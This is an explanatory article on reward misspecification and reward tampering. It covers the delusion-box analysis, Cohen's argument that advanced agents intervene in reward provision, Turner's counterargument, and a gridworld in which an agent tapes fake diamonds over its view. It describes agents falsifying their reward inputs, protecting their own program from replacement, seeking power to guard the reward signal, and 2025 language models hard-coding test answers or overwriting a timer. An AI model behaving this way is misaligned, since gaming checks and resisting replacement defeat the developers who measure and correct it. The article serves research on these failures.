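# Reward misspecification when a system's outputs change the inputs its reward function later receives

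## What a reward function sees and what its author assumes

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the task a designer wants a machine-learning system to do and the score the system learns to maximise. One form occurs when the system's outputs change the information on which its later scores depend. A designer who scores a recommendation service by its users' ratings assumes, for example, that the service has not shaped the users' tastes, and one who scores a programming assistant by test results assumes that nobody has edited the tests. A system that can influence the users or edit the tests can break these assumptions and get a high score without doing the task. The known examples range from a thought experiment published in 2011 to language-model agents of 2025 and 2026.

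### The loop from action to reward

Most of these examples come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by letting it act and scoring the results. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the field, defines the basic terms. An agent (the learner) interacts with an environment (everything outside it) over a series of time steps. At each step the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. One step later the agent receives a number, the reward, and enters a new state. It aims to maximise the reward it collects over the long run. A robot that gathers empty cans might get +1 for each can and −3 each time its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

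Outside toy problems, the agent rarely has access to the full state. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) therefore describes an agent that receives an observation, such as a camera image, and acts on a policy. Training adjusts this policy, which maps the history of actions and observations so far to probabilities for the next action.

In the textbook, the computation of the reward counts as part of the environment because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. The programmer of a board-game simulator can more or less guarantee this, but nobody can guarantee it for a robot in an office or an assistant that talks to the person who rates it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls this condition the secure feedback assumption, which means that the reward the agent observes always matches the true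 reward.

Dropping the assumption means keeping two rewards apart, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) do in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The intended reward, R*(s), depends on the state of the world s. It is the score that would track the task the designer wants done. The observed reward, R(o), is the score the system actually receives, and it depends only on the reward input o: an image, a rating, a log. In simplified notation the loop runs like this:

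1. The action changes the world: sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ).
2. The new state and the action together shape the next input: oₜ₊₁ = O(sₜ₊₁, aₜ).
3. The input sets the reward: rₜ₊₁ = R(oₜ₊₁).
4. The policy picks the next action, aₜ₊₁, and the loop starts again.

(T and O can both involve chance.) The designer writes only R. The input assumption is whatever the designer takes for granted about O in expecting R(O(s, a)) to stay close to R*(s) in every state the system will reach. R does not enforce this assumption. Because the action appears in the first two lines, the system can change its score either by changing the facts or by changing how the facts turn into an input. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that designers seldom make such assumptions explicitly. More often, the assumptions are details that nobody considered.

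### A robot that can clean the floor or cover the lens

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives an early description of the problem, using a hypothetical office robot that earns reward for an environment free of messes. The robot might disable its vision, cover messes with material it cannot see through, or hide when people are around who could tell it about new kinds of mess.

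Suppose the robot has four turns on a floor with four patches of dirt. Each turn it can clean one patch or drape a cloth over its camera. After each turn it loses one point for every patch the camera detects, but the designer wants it to lose one point for every patch on the floor.

| Policy | Patches on the floor after each turn | Patches the camera reports | Total observed reward | Total intended reward |
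|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean every turn | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Cover the lens, then stand still | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −16 |

While the lens is clear, R(o) and R*(s) agree exactly, for any amount of dirt. An engineer who checked the reward function against a thousand photographs of floors would find no error, because the camera counts correctly and the arithmetic is right. The mistake is the assumption that o equals the number of patches on the floor, which the robot can make false with a single action, covering the lens. Once the lens is covered, the robot scores 0 whether or not it cleans, so the observed reward gives it no further reason to clean, and any penalty for battery use, however small, would favour standing still.

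Amodei and colleagues argued that bad objectives have general causes, which individual competence does not remove, so this designer's failure to think of the cloth need not have been carelessness. One cause is that a task usually concerns the state of the outside world, which the agent can confirm only through imperfect perception ("partially observed goals"). Another is that objectives can amplify themselves. For example, a system that shows popular advertisements in larger type makes them more popular still. Some physical device, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, also has to compute the reward, so an agent with a wide enough range of action could reach it. They conceded that these problems might not occur in the relatively simple systems of 2016, or that engineers could correct them in testing without much harm.

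### Four ways to a high score with the task undone

In the cleaning example the fault lies in the input, but a reward function can also fail when its input is accurate. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The score was accurate, since the boat really did hit the targets, but the agent had reached states that the reward function overvalues. Krakovna and colleagues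 use the boat as an example of specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. The term applies however that happens, so it includes the covered lens as well.

Falsifying the input is a different route. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. In their definition an agent tampers with its reward input when it changes the relation between the input and the task-relevant features of the world beyond the intended range of variation. Both qualifications do some work. The relation varies harmlessly all the time, as when a robot turns its head and its camera shows a different part of the room. And the definition refers to task-relevant features because a camera with a photograph held in front of it still shows, quite correctly,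 whatever is in front of it. (Their own model is a grid on which an agent can add pictures of diamonds to its view.)

A system can also change the people or things being measured while the measurement stays accurate. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's reports of satisfaction. If the assistant made the user dependent on addictive games, the user's preferences would become easier to predict and satisfy, and the user would sincerely give higher ratings. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a similar case in which a recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, either by driving some of them away or by changing what the rest are interested in. They use "auto-induced distributional shift"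 to mean any change in the distribution of a system's inputs that its own outputs cause. Such a shift can be what the designer wants, as when a collision alarm changes its own data because drivers brake and the predicted crashes do not happen.

The last route is to change the reward function or the feedback that trains it. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, containing a reward function that always returns the maximum. They also cite a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets players execute arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use this bug to set the score directly.

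In two of these four failures, falsified inputs and real changes to the people or world behind the inputs, the system's outputs change what the reward function later receives. In both, the reward function runs exactly as its author wrote it, but on inputs whose origin the author misjudged. The boat's failure did not depend on such a misjudgement, because its inputs arose as everyone expected. When an agent rewrites its reward function, the author's rule is no longer in use.

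These categories are less distinct than this suggests, because the distinction depends largely on what counts as the state. If the state includes the cloth on the lens, covering the lens is one more way of reaching a state that the reward function overvalues. It counts as tampering only after somebody has decided which facts belong to the task and how far the view of them may vary, and two sensible designers might decide differently. Leike and colleagues raise an intermediate case in which the camera works and the scene is real, but the agent has arranged its surroundings into an adversarial input that makes a learned reward model give a wrongly high score.

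These distinctions become even less clear when a system can influence people. Krakovna and colleagues consider a system that routes traffic and find no clear distinction between satisfying its users' preferences with useful directions and nudging them to choose destinations that are easier to reach. Influencing a user who rates the system changes an input to the reward function if the rating is the score, and changes the reward function itself if a reward model trains on the rating. A single conversation could have both effects.

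These distinctions matter when choosing a remedy. According to Leike and colleagues, a better reward model would in principle fix cases where the reward function overvalues something, whereas tampering may call for stronger protection of the software, the hardware and the feedback. Making the cleaning robot's reward function more accurate would not have helped, because it already matched the intended reward on every image from a clear lens.

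### The word "wireheading"

Much of the older literature discusses these failures under the name wireheading, and readers should be wary of it. The word goes back to experiments by Olds and Milner in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centre stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected to eat and sleep. Writers on AI then stretched it in several directions:

- Everitt and colleagues report its use for tampering with the program that computes the reward, or with that program's output.
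- *AIXIjs* (2017) applies it to an agent that takes direct control of its reward signal, its sensors, or both.
- *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as interference with the measurement process, and so as a subset of reward hacking.
- *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) stretches it to any pursuit of reward out of line with the system's long-term objectives, which would take in the boat.

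A single paper can need two senses of "wireheading". *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes "direct" wireheading, where an agent uses self-delusion to satisfy its existing objective, from cases where the agent shifts the evidence about its objective towards something easier to satisfy. The terms "input tampering" and "reward function tampering" are clumsier, but they name the part of the loop that has changed.

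### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

A given robot may not cover the lens even if doing so would increase its reward. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three stages. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would increase the system's performance score. The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner would learn the behaviour at above-chance levels, given enough capacity and training experience; otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it performs the behaviour.

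Suppose the cleaning robot's cloth now lies in a cupboard and fetching it takes a turn. Fetching and then covering earns −4, 0, 0, 0, for a total of −4. That still beats the −6 for cleaning, so the incentive to fetch the cloth is present. Myopic training credits each action only with its immediate score. It favors cleaning at the first turn, because cleaning scores −3 and fetching scores −4, so the incentive stays hidden. A method that credits each action with the rewards of the remaining turns reveals the incentive, though the robot may still fail to pursue it, perhaps because it never opened the cupboard during training.

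Hiding an incentive is weaker than forbidding the behaviour. If the myopic robot is given a cloth at the start, covering the lens gives an immediate reward of 0, against −3 for cleaning, so myopia no longer keeps it from covering the lens. Krueger and colleagues warn that a designer may not know that an incentive is present, or that some property of the training method hides it, and may then expose it by changing the method for an unrelated reason. In their experiments, adding an outer loop that selected among learners was enough to reveal incentives that the original training had hidden, even though the performance measure was unchanged. Good behaviour in a trial is also hard to interpret, since a system may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or chance.

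On a fixed dataset, a system has no incentive to change later inputs because its outputs cannot affect them. Much of machine learning assumes that examples come independently from one unchanging distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption). A stored collection of photographs or ratings satisfies this assumption in at least one way, since the next example stays the same whatever the system outputs. An objective can therefore pass every check on stored data and still fail once the system's outputs affect its later inputs.

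A medical example shows that the problem can arise without any ingenuity on the system's part. Krueger and colleagues cite work by Caruana and colleagues (2015) in which patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk of pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, but it existed because these patients had received more aggressive care. A hospital that relied on the prediction to treat them less aggressively would remove the reason for their low risk, changing the conditions under which the model had been accurate.

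Learned reward functions show a similar weakness. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained a reward model for Atari video games, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's reward according to the frozen model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted. The game frames were genuine, but the new agent's behaviour produced inputs that the model scored wrongly, and because the model was frozen, it was not updated with corrections. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) makes a similar general point that strong performance on inputs like those in training gives little guarantee once the inputs deviate from them.

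Sutton and Barto's textbook advises designers to use the reward to specify what they want achieved, not how. Krueger and colleagues' argument reveals a problem with this advice when the system can change its inputs. A system rewarded for predicting clicks accurately gets the same score whether it becomes better at predicting or makes its users more predictable. Unless the designer builds a preference between the two into the score, the choice of training method helps determine which happens, even if no one chose the method with that in mind.

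## The delusion box: an ideal agent that controls its own observations

A limited learner may never discover that it can interfere with its own observations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011) asked what an ideal agent would do if it could write its own observations. Their agents are versions of AIXI, a theoretical design by Marcus Hutter. AIXI treats every computer program that fits its observations so far as a possible description of its environment, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward over the steps ahead. AIXI can't be built because no computer could carry out the full calculation. But because an ideal agent always finds the best strategy for its objective, its behaviour shows what the objective favours, without the effects of limited ability or quirks of training.

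Ring and Orseau split the world in two. An inner environment contains everything the designer cares about, and at each step it emits an observation, eₜ. This observation passes through a "delusion box", which applies a function d, and the agent receives only the result:

oₜ = dₜ(eₜ)

The agent writes d itself, since each of its actions consists of an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program for the box to run. At the start, d returns every observation unchanged, and the designer's input assumption is that it always will. The inner environment does not receive the program, so it is not affected when the agent changes it. For the cleaning robot, the box would be a cloth over the lens that could display any picture the robot chose.

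The agent does not know in advance that its actions have these two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider the box sufficiently probable for their arguments to hold. They call their results "statements" backed by "arguments" because they could not prove all of them as theorems.

### Four objectives and what each does with the box

The reward-maximising agent receives a number between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility at each step is that number. If the box exists, the agent can program it to replace the number with 1 every time. How confident must it be before it tries? Let p be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and let r be the average reward per step it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau compare two limits:

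- Using the box is worth at least p, because the box pays 1 if it exists.
- Leaving the box alone is worth at most p·r + (1 − p)·1, which equals 1 − p(1 − r).

The agent must therefore use the box when p > 1 − p(1 − r). This simplifies to p(2 − r) > 1, or p > 1/(2 − r).

With r = 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. At p = 0.8, using the box is worth at least 0.8 and leaving it alone is worth at most 0.68. A higher reward without the box raises the threshold (to about 0.91 at r = 0.9), but for any r below 1, a sufficiently confident agent will switch to using the box.

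The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because both limits use the assumptions least favourable to choosing the box. They assume that if the box does not exist, an agent that tried to use it gets nothing, while an agent that did not try gets a perfect score. Suppose instead that honest behaviour earns 0.6 whether or not the box exists, and that a failed attempt to use the box earns 0.5. Then the agent prefers the box when p + 0.5(1 − p) > 0.6, or p > 0.2. An agent may therefore well use the box when p is below 0.71, which is only the bound above which it certainly will.

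The goal-seeking agent's utility is 1 at the step when its observations first satisfy some goal and 0 at every other step. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal has n steps, and that reaching the goal without the box takes L steps. Faking the sequence has a value of at least p·2⁻ⁿ, compared with 2⁻ᴸ for reaching the goal without the box, so the agent uses the box by the time p exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ᴸ. If faking takes three steps and reaching the goal without the box takes ten, the threshold is 1/128. Because of the discounting, this agent uses the box at a much lower p than the reward-maximiser does.

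The prediction-seeking agent receives a reward of 1 when it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise. Each mistake lets it discard at least half the weight of the environments it still considers possible, so it would make about ten mistakes before identifying an environment with a prior weight of 1/1,024. Environments that contain a delusion box have more weight as a group than the true environment alone. If the group's weight were 1/8, the agent would need only about three mistakes to become convinced it had a box. It would then program the box to produce perfectly predictable observations and avoid the remaining mistakes.

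Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designer intended. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of all the environments that fit the history h, so it does best by ruling out as many environments as it can. Observations it programs into the box cannot help it do this, because it already knows what they will be. In the example with a weight of 1/8, such a box could never bring ρ(h) below 1/8, but real observations of the inner environment could bring it down towards 1/1,024. Ring and Orseau claim only that the optimal version of this agent, which already knows its environment, will not consistently use the box, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

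They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This recommendation is hard to use because most designers want something other than knowledge. For example, a knowledge-seeking agent that learns everything about a dirty floor has no reason to clean it. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard instead proposed computing utility from the agent's model of the environment.

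### Why an agent with a perfect score keeps acting

A reward-maximiser with a working delusion box has all the reward it can get, which might make it harmless, but the setup so far doesn't test this because nothing in it could hurt the agent. Ring and Orseau next placed the agent's program inside the inner environment, which could read and overwrite it. They also defined a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its program is the original one and 0 otherwise.

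In the special case they analyse, the environment can replace the reward-maximiser only with a "simpleton" that repeats one action forever and sets the box to output 0. The box can alter the agent's reward, but the agent still sees what the inner environment emits. The argument then takes three steps:

1. While its program is intact, the optimal reward-maximiser sets the box to 1 and receives a reward of 1.
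2. Once the simpleton has replaced it, the reward is 0.
3. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. Since both agents look equally far ahead, they choose the same actions.

The agent no longer pursues its task and attends to the world only to detect threats to its program. Ring and Orseau believe that real reward-maximisers with access to such a box would behave the same way "under reasonable circumstances", but their argument covers only two possible programs and an agent that already knows its environment.

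To fake its goal, a goal-seeker generally has to replace its whole view of the world. This leaves it unable to see danger, so it might first look for safety, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could find by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. A prediction-seeker has the same problem, because watching for danger means accepting observations it may fail to predict. The knowledge-seeker also protects its program, because it needs intelligence to learn, but survival alone does not satisfy it.

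### Can an agent learn what its reward stands for?

Ring and Orseau built the pursuit of the reward number into their agent. An agent that instead tried to work out what its designer meant by the reward would not necessarily be safer. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that observation can never settle what the designer meant. When a designer sends a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, the agent has to determine what that something is. It may conclude that the satisfactory thing was the sending of the reward. No observation can refute this, because whatever the agent learns about its goal reaches it as another message.

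In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained the argument with a thought experiment. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that truthfully reports how good the world is. A camera points at the display, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The reward could equal the number on the box, which Cohen calls the "distal" hypothesis, or the number the camera captures, which he calls the "proximal" hypothesis. Both hypotheses fit every reward the agent has received.

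The agent can distinguish between the two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, because the agent's reward comes from the camera. So the test can refute only the hypothesis the designer wanted the agent to hold.

One suggestion was that the designer could hold up the paper during training and press a button to tell the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen answered that the agent could keep the proximal hypothesis by amending it slightly, so that reward is what the camera sees as long as nobody is pressing the button. He allowed that enough complications of this kind might lead an agent to dismiss the hypothesis from the start, and said he would be interested to see people investigate this.

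Getting from this ambiguity to a disaster takes six assumptions. Cohen defends them in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, and for most of them he also describes agents that would break them:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a human does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, weighing what it costs to learn something against the benefit. Cohen has designed a "pessimistic" agent that does not.
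3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis. An agent that has only ever played chess probably does have one, since "winning pays" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates chess.
4. Testing the two hypotheses is possible and cheap. For a myopic agent, a test uses up a larger share of the future it cares about.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it. Sealing the agent and its operator in a room together might supply such an argument.
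6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win. Here the weaker players are people.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead the agent to test the hypotheses and adopt the proximal one, and the last two concern what it does next. An agent that wants the camera to see a high number for as long as possible benefits from anything that protects the camera. Cohen's interviewer suggested that it might just seal the room and keep people out. Cohen replied, "But what if a comet comes?" As long as some risk to the reward remains, more resources can reduce it, and the objective gives the agent no reason to stop. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) had already described this as an incentive to gain arbitrary power in order to intervene in the provision of reward. It is similar to Ring and Orseau's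 survival result, except that the agent protects the camera instead of its own program.

Cohen does not treat the assumptions as certain. In deliberately optimistic estimates, he gave a 40 percent chance that assumption 2 fails for at least 40 percent of the very advanced agents that incautious developers would run. He gave only a 10 percent chance that every one of those agents violates at least one assumption.

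### Turner's objection: training does not make reward the goal

All of this concerns agents that try to maximise reward. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, denied that reinforcement learning generally produces such agents. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. He pointed out that, in practice, the training algorithm uses reward to adjust a network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. The network need not represent reward at all, let alone try to maximise it.

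Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. Each reward causes an update that strengthens whatever computations got the trash there, such as recognising it and steering towards it. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. Turner asks why it would press the button, when no earlier update strengthened any computation about pressing it. A robot that cares about putting trash away may even have a reason to avoid the button, because it can foresee that rewarding itself for pressing buttons would make it care about pressing them instead.

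Turner thinks training can select for high reward without producing systems that seek it, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

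Turner concedes that AIXI would kill everyone and then wirehead forever, but he doubts that AIXI is the limit of anything people will train. In a note added in 2023, he restricted the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not learn a model of the world for planning. He therefore disputes whether trained systems resemble Ring and Orseau's agents, but not their results about those agents.

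Replying in the comments beneath the essay, Paul Christiano argued that a policy that chooses actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task, so gradient descent should select it over time. Training would settle on task completion only if the reward matched it perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that even small mismatches matter. If the cleaning robot's camera cannot see under the sofa, for example, a policy that aims at what the camera records will skip that spot and score slightly better than one that aims at a clean floor. Ordinary training then favours policies that aim at reward, even if the robot never has an opportunity to cover the lens.

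Steve Byrnes was less sure what training would lead an agent to want. After a few early successes, it might come to want the completed task, the reward or both. If it mostly wants the completed task and understands its own situation, it might deliberately avoid the experiences that would teach it to want reward. Other features of training, such as regularization, can also favour a policy that gets slightly less reward.

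Cohen's own reply considers an agent that is given one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must quickly work out what produces reward in each game, test its guesses, and then pursue whatever works. Cohen calls this deliberately optimizing reward, and he sees no reason why an agent that had learned the strategy would use it only in games. The example shows that a broadly capable agent must be able to seek reward. It is weaker evidence that the agent would choose reward over the task when the two conflict, which Turner's definition requires. A person who uses the score to figure out a new game may still not want to hack the scoreboard.

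The type of algorithm also matters. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted in response to Turner, cites the writer Gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Jacob Cannell made the related objection that an agent that can predict how future updates will change it can also predict future reward, and should normally pursue that reward. Turner replied that such an agent could avoid the reward, as people avoid a vice they know would become a habit.

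### Tampering by plan and tampering by habit

Most of these arguments are about planning, but a system can learn to tamper without a plan. Suppose the cleaning robot brushes against a shelf early in training and a cloth falls over its lens. Its next score is higher than cleaning would have earned, so the update makes brushing against the shelf more likely. After enough repetitions, the robot covers its lens routinely, even though it has no concept of a camera. Turner accepts that if a robot hits its reward button while exploring, training will make it more likely to hit the button again, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can model the effects of pressing it.

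A habit of this kind can form only if the tampering happens during training, and it may not carry over to new circumstances. The robot that learned to knock down a cloth might ignore a loose camera cable. A robot that plans for reward and knows how cameras work could recognise that tampering with either would work, and it could do so for the first time after training had ended. The absence of tampering during training is therefore much stronger evidence that a system lacks the habit than that it will not plan to tamper. Ring and Orseau's reward-maximiser plans, and it uses the box once p is high enough, whether or not it has ever been rewarded for doing so. Cohen's agent also plans, since it runs an experiment to find out what controls its reward. Turner's argument, if correct, makes such planners unlikely but does not make the habit less likely.

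Language models complicate this because they are trained on text about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged the point in a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He had assumed that a system would learn about reward only after training had given it other aims, but a language model can start out with thoughts about reward, which training can then strengthen. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that reinforcement learning will not produce them spontaneously.

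Turner does not count test-gaming by 2025 models as evidence against his view. He classes hard-coding the expected answers to a set of tests as specification gaming, because the model has found an unintended way to pass them. Commenting as TurnTrout on OpenAI's results with its reasoning models, he said that the AI optimizes for things like passing the tests and not for reward in his sense. He also cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a model step by step into rewriting its own reward function, which it did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he admits that nobody knows how to test reliably why a model did something. Even when a model writes "to get higher reward" in its reasoning, the phrase may only mean "to do well".

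Readers of the follow-up questioned how much his distinction matters. One thought that models like OpenAI's o3 do want to "solve the task", but in a sense closer to the reward than to what people intended, so tampering with the test code counts as solving it. Another asked what a developer should do differently after learning that a model was a "true" reward optimizer. One answer was that protecting the reward function would matter more, and the developer would have less reason to worry that the system might learn some goal other than its training objective.

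A third reader brought up a model that was supposed to speed up a function but instead overwrote the timer to return 0. Someone replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, much like a camera. If so, input tampering does not require a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. A model whose goal is a low timer reading, rather than the reward computed from it, could still achieve that goal by tampering with the timer. Turner's argument is therefore more reassuring about systems that might rewrite their reward function than about systems that might falsify its inputs.

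## Fake diamonds in a gridworld: a formal model and two remedies

Ring and Orseau's delusion box gives an agent complete control over its observations. Most real systems have only partial control, and many of the ways they change their own view are harmless. To separate harmless changes from tampering, Everitt and colleagues treat the link between the world and the reward input as a variable in its own right:

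Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Here Sₜ is the state of the world at step t, Oₜ is the observation the reward function receives, and Θₜ (theta) describes how that observation depends on the facts that matter to the task. For a camera, Θₜ would cover where it points, whether the lens is clean and whether anything is stuck to it. The agent's actions can change Sₜ, Θₜ or both. The designer intends Θₜ to stay within some range, wide enough to let a robot turn its head. The agent tampers with its reward input if it pushes Θₜ outside that range.

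A rough practical test of the link is to change a fact that matters to the task and see whether the observation changes. Moving a diamond in front of a clear lens changes the image, but if a photograph covers the lens, the image stays the same wherever the diamond goes.

### What a causal diagram can rule out

Everitt and colleagues look for incentives to tamper by drawing causal influence diagrams. In these drawings a square stands for a decision, a diamond for a reward and a circle for anything else. A solid arrow means that one thing may affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The path that matters for input tampering has three arrows:

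A₁ → Θ₂ → O₂ → R₂

The agent's first action can change how the state of the world produces the next observation, which determines the reward. The designer would prefer the agent to earn its reward by changing the state itself, along the path A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂.

In their terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event raises its observed reward. This is close to what Krueger and colleagues call a present incentive. Changing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. If the diagram is accurate and has no such path, no agent, however capable, can gain reward by changing the variable.

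A path does not prove that the incentive exists. An arrow means only that one variable *may* depend on another, and the actual probabilities may include no such dependence. If the reward function gave the maximum reward for every observation, the agent would gain nothing by tampering, yet the diagram would look the same. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard reinforcement-learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its inputs.

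Stronger results require stronger assumptions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent that observes only part of its world does better by rewiring its reward than by any course of action without tampering. The proof assumes outright that the rewired reward exceeds every legitimate one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) concludes that the policy with the highest long-term expected reward is one that tampers with the reward mechanism. That conclusion draws on Cohen and colleagues' argument, and therefore on assumptions about what the agent can learn and reach, which cannot be derived from a diagram.

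The diagrams remain useful for ruling out incentives. *MONA* (2025) uses the path rule to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with a method that credits each action with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. An action can have an incentive to control every later state and reward under ordinary reinforcement learning, but only the state and rewards of its own step under the other method. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) extends this family of models and lists reward tampering among the safety problems researchers have applied them to.

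### One real diamond against four pictures

The paper's running example is a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time and pushes objects by walking into them. The task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. Two special squares let the agent add fake diamonds or fake rocks to its view. The paper's text puts these squares at the top of the board and its drawing puts them at the bottom, so the layout assumed here follows the drawing:

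| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | | | Goal | Goal |
| Row 2 | | | Diamond | Goal | Goal |
| Row 3 | | Agent | | | Rock |
| Row 4 | Adds a fake diamond | Adds a fake rock | | | |

The agent can see only four squares at a time, which we assume form a two-by-two block with its own square at the lower left. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the most recent view of the goal area. Each visit to the fake-diamond square adds a picture of a diamond to one of the four positions in the agent's view. The picture stays there as the agent moves, as if taped to its lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth picture, all the pictures disappear.

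An honest agent steps up and then right, which pushes the diamond into the goal area. It earns 1 per step from the second move onwards. A tampering agent reaches the fake-diamond square in two moves and spends six more stepping off and back on, which gives it four pictures. It then walks five squares to the lower-left corner of the goal area. The four squares in view now all belong to the goal area and appear to contain diamonds, so the agent earns 4 per step even though the real diamond has not moved.

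| Moves made | Honest route: total observed reward | Tampering route: total observed reward | Tampering route: total intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 14 | 15 | 0 |
| 50 | 49 | 155 | 0 |

(The tampering route earns 1 on move 11 and 2 on move 12, as the goal area comes into view, and 4 on every move after that.)

Tampering takes longer to set up and earns less total reward over the first 14 moves. An agent choosing between the two would push the real diamond if it planned 14 moves ahead, but tape pictures to its lens if it planned 15. A designer who tested the agent only in short episodes might never see it tamper.

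The example also shows that a diagram alone doesn't determine whether faking a diamond yields more reward than pushing the real one. Suppose the designer, knowing that the board has only one diamond, capped the reward at 1 per step. The path from action to Θ to observation to reward would still be there, but pushing the real diamond would now yield more reward, because it takes two moves and faking one takes longer. If the real diamond were on the far side of the board, faking could again yield more.

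### When the agent needs the view it falsifies

The pictures cover the agent's own view as well as the reward function's. This hardly matters on this board, because an agent that knows the layout can find the goal area by counting its steps. In a less predictable environment, it might get lost. If an agent with a covered lens reaches the goal area with probability q, its expected long-run reward is 4q per step, compared with 1 for delivering the real diamond. Tampering therefore earns less than delivering the diamond when q is below 1/4.

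Everitt and colleagues find the same restraint in their diagram, where arrows run from each observation to the agent's next action and from there to later rewards. An agent that receives the same observations as its reward function therefore has some reason to keep them informative.

An agent with its own camera loses that reason not to tamper. It can tape pictures over the reward function's lens and still see where it is going, which raises q to 1 and makes tampering worth the full 4 per step. Ring and Orseau's argument about survival assumed this kind of separation, since their box altered the agent's reward while the agent still saw the world accurately. A designer might give the reward function a separate camera to keep it out of the agent's reach, but if the agent can reach that camera, the separation makes tampering more attractive.

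### Rewards that depend on the whole history

The reward function on the board uses only the latest view of the goal area. One remedy is to give it the complete record of observations and actions:

Rₜ = R(O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ, Aₜ)

Suppose some deterministic policy, one that always responds to the same history with the same action, reliably does the task. The history shows at every step whether the agent has departed from this policy, so a reward function can give reward only while the agent follows it. In the gridworld, this function would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops. The tampering agent would lose its reward on its first move, before it taped anything to the lens.

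This proves that a suitable reward function exists but gives no practical way to write one. A designer who could list the right action for every history would already have the policy and could install it directly. Designers need a reward function that recognises the finished task however the agent gets there. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this can be hard when the agent can influence how facts turn into observations.

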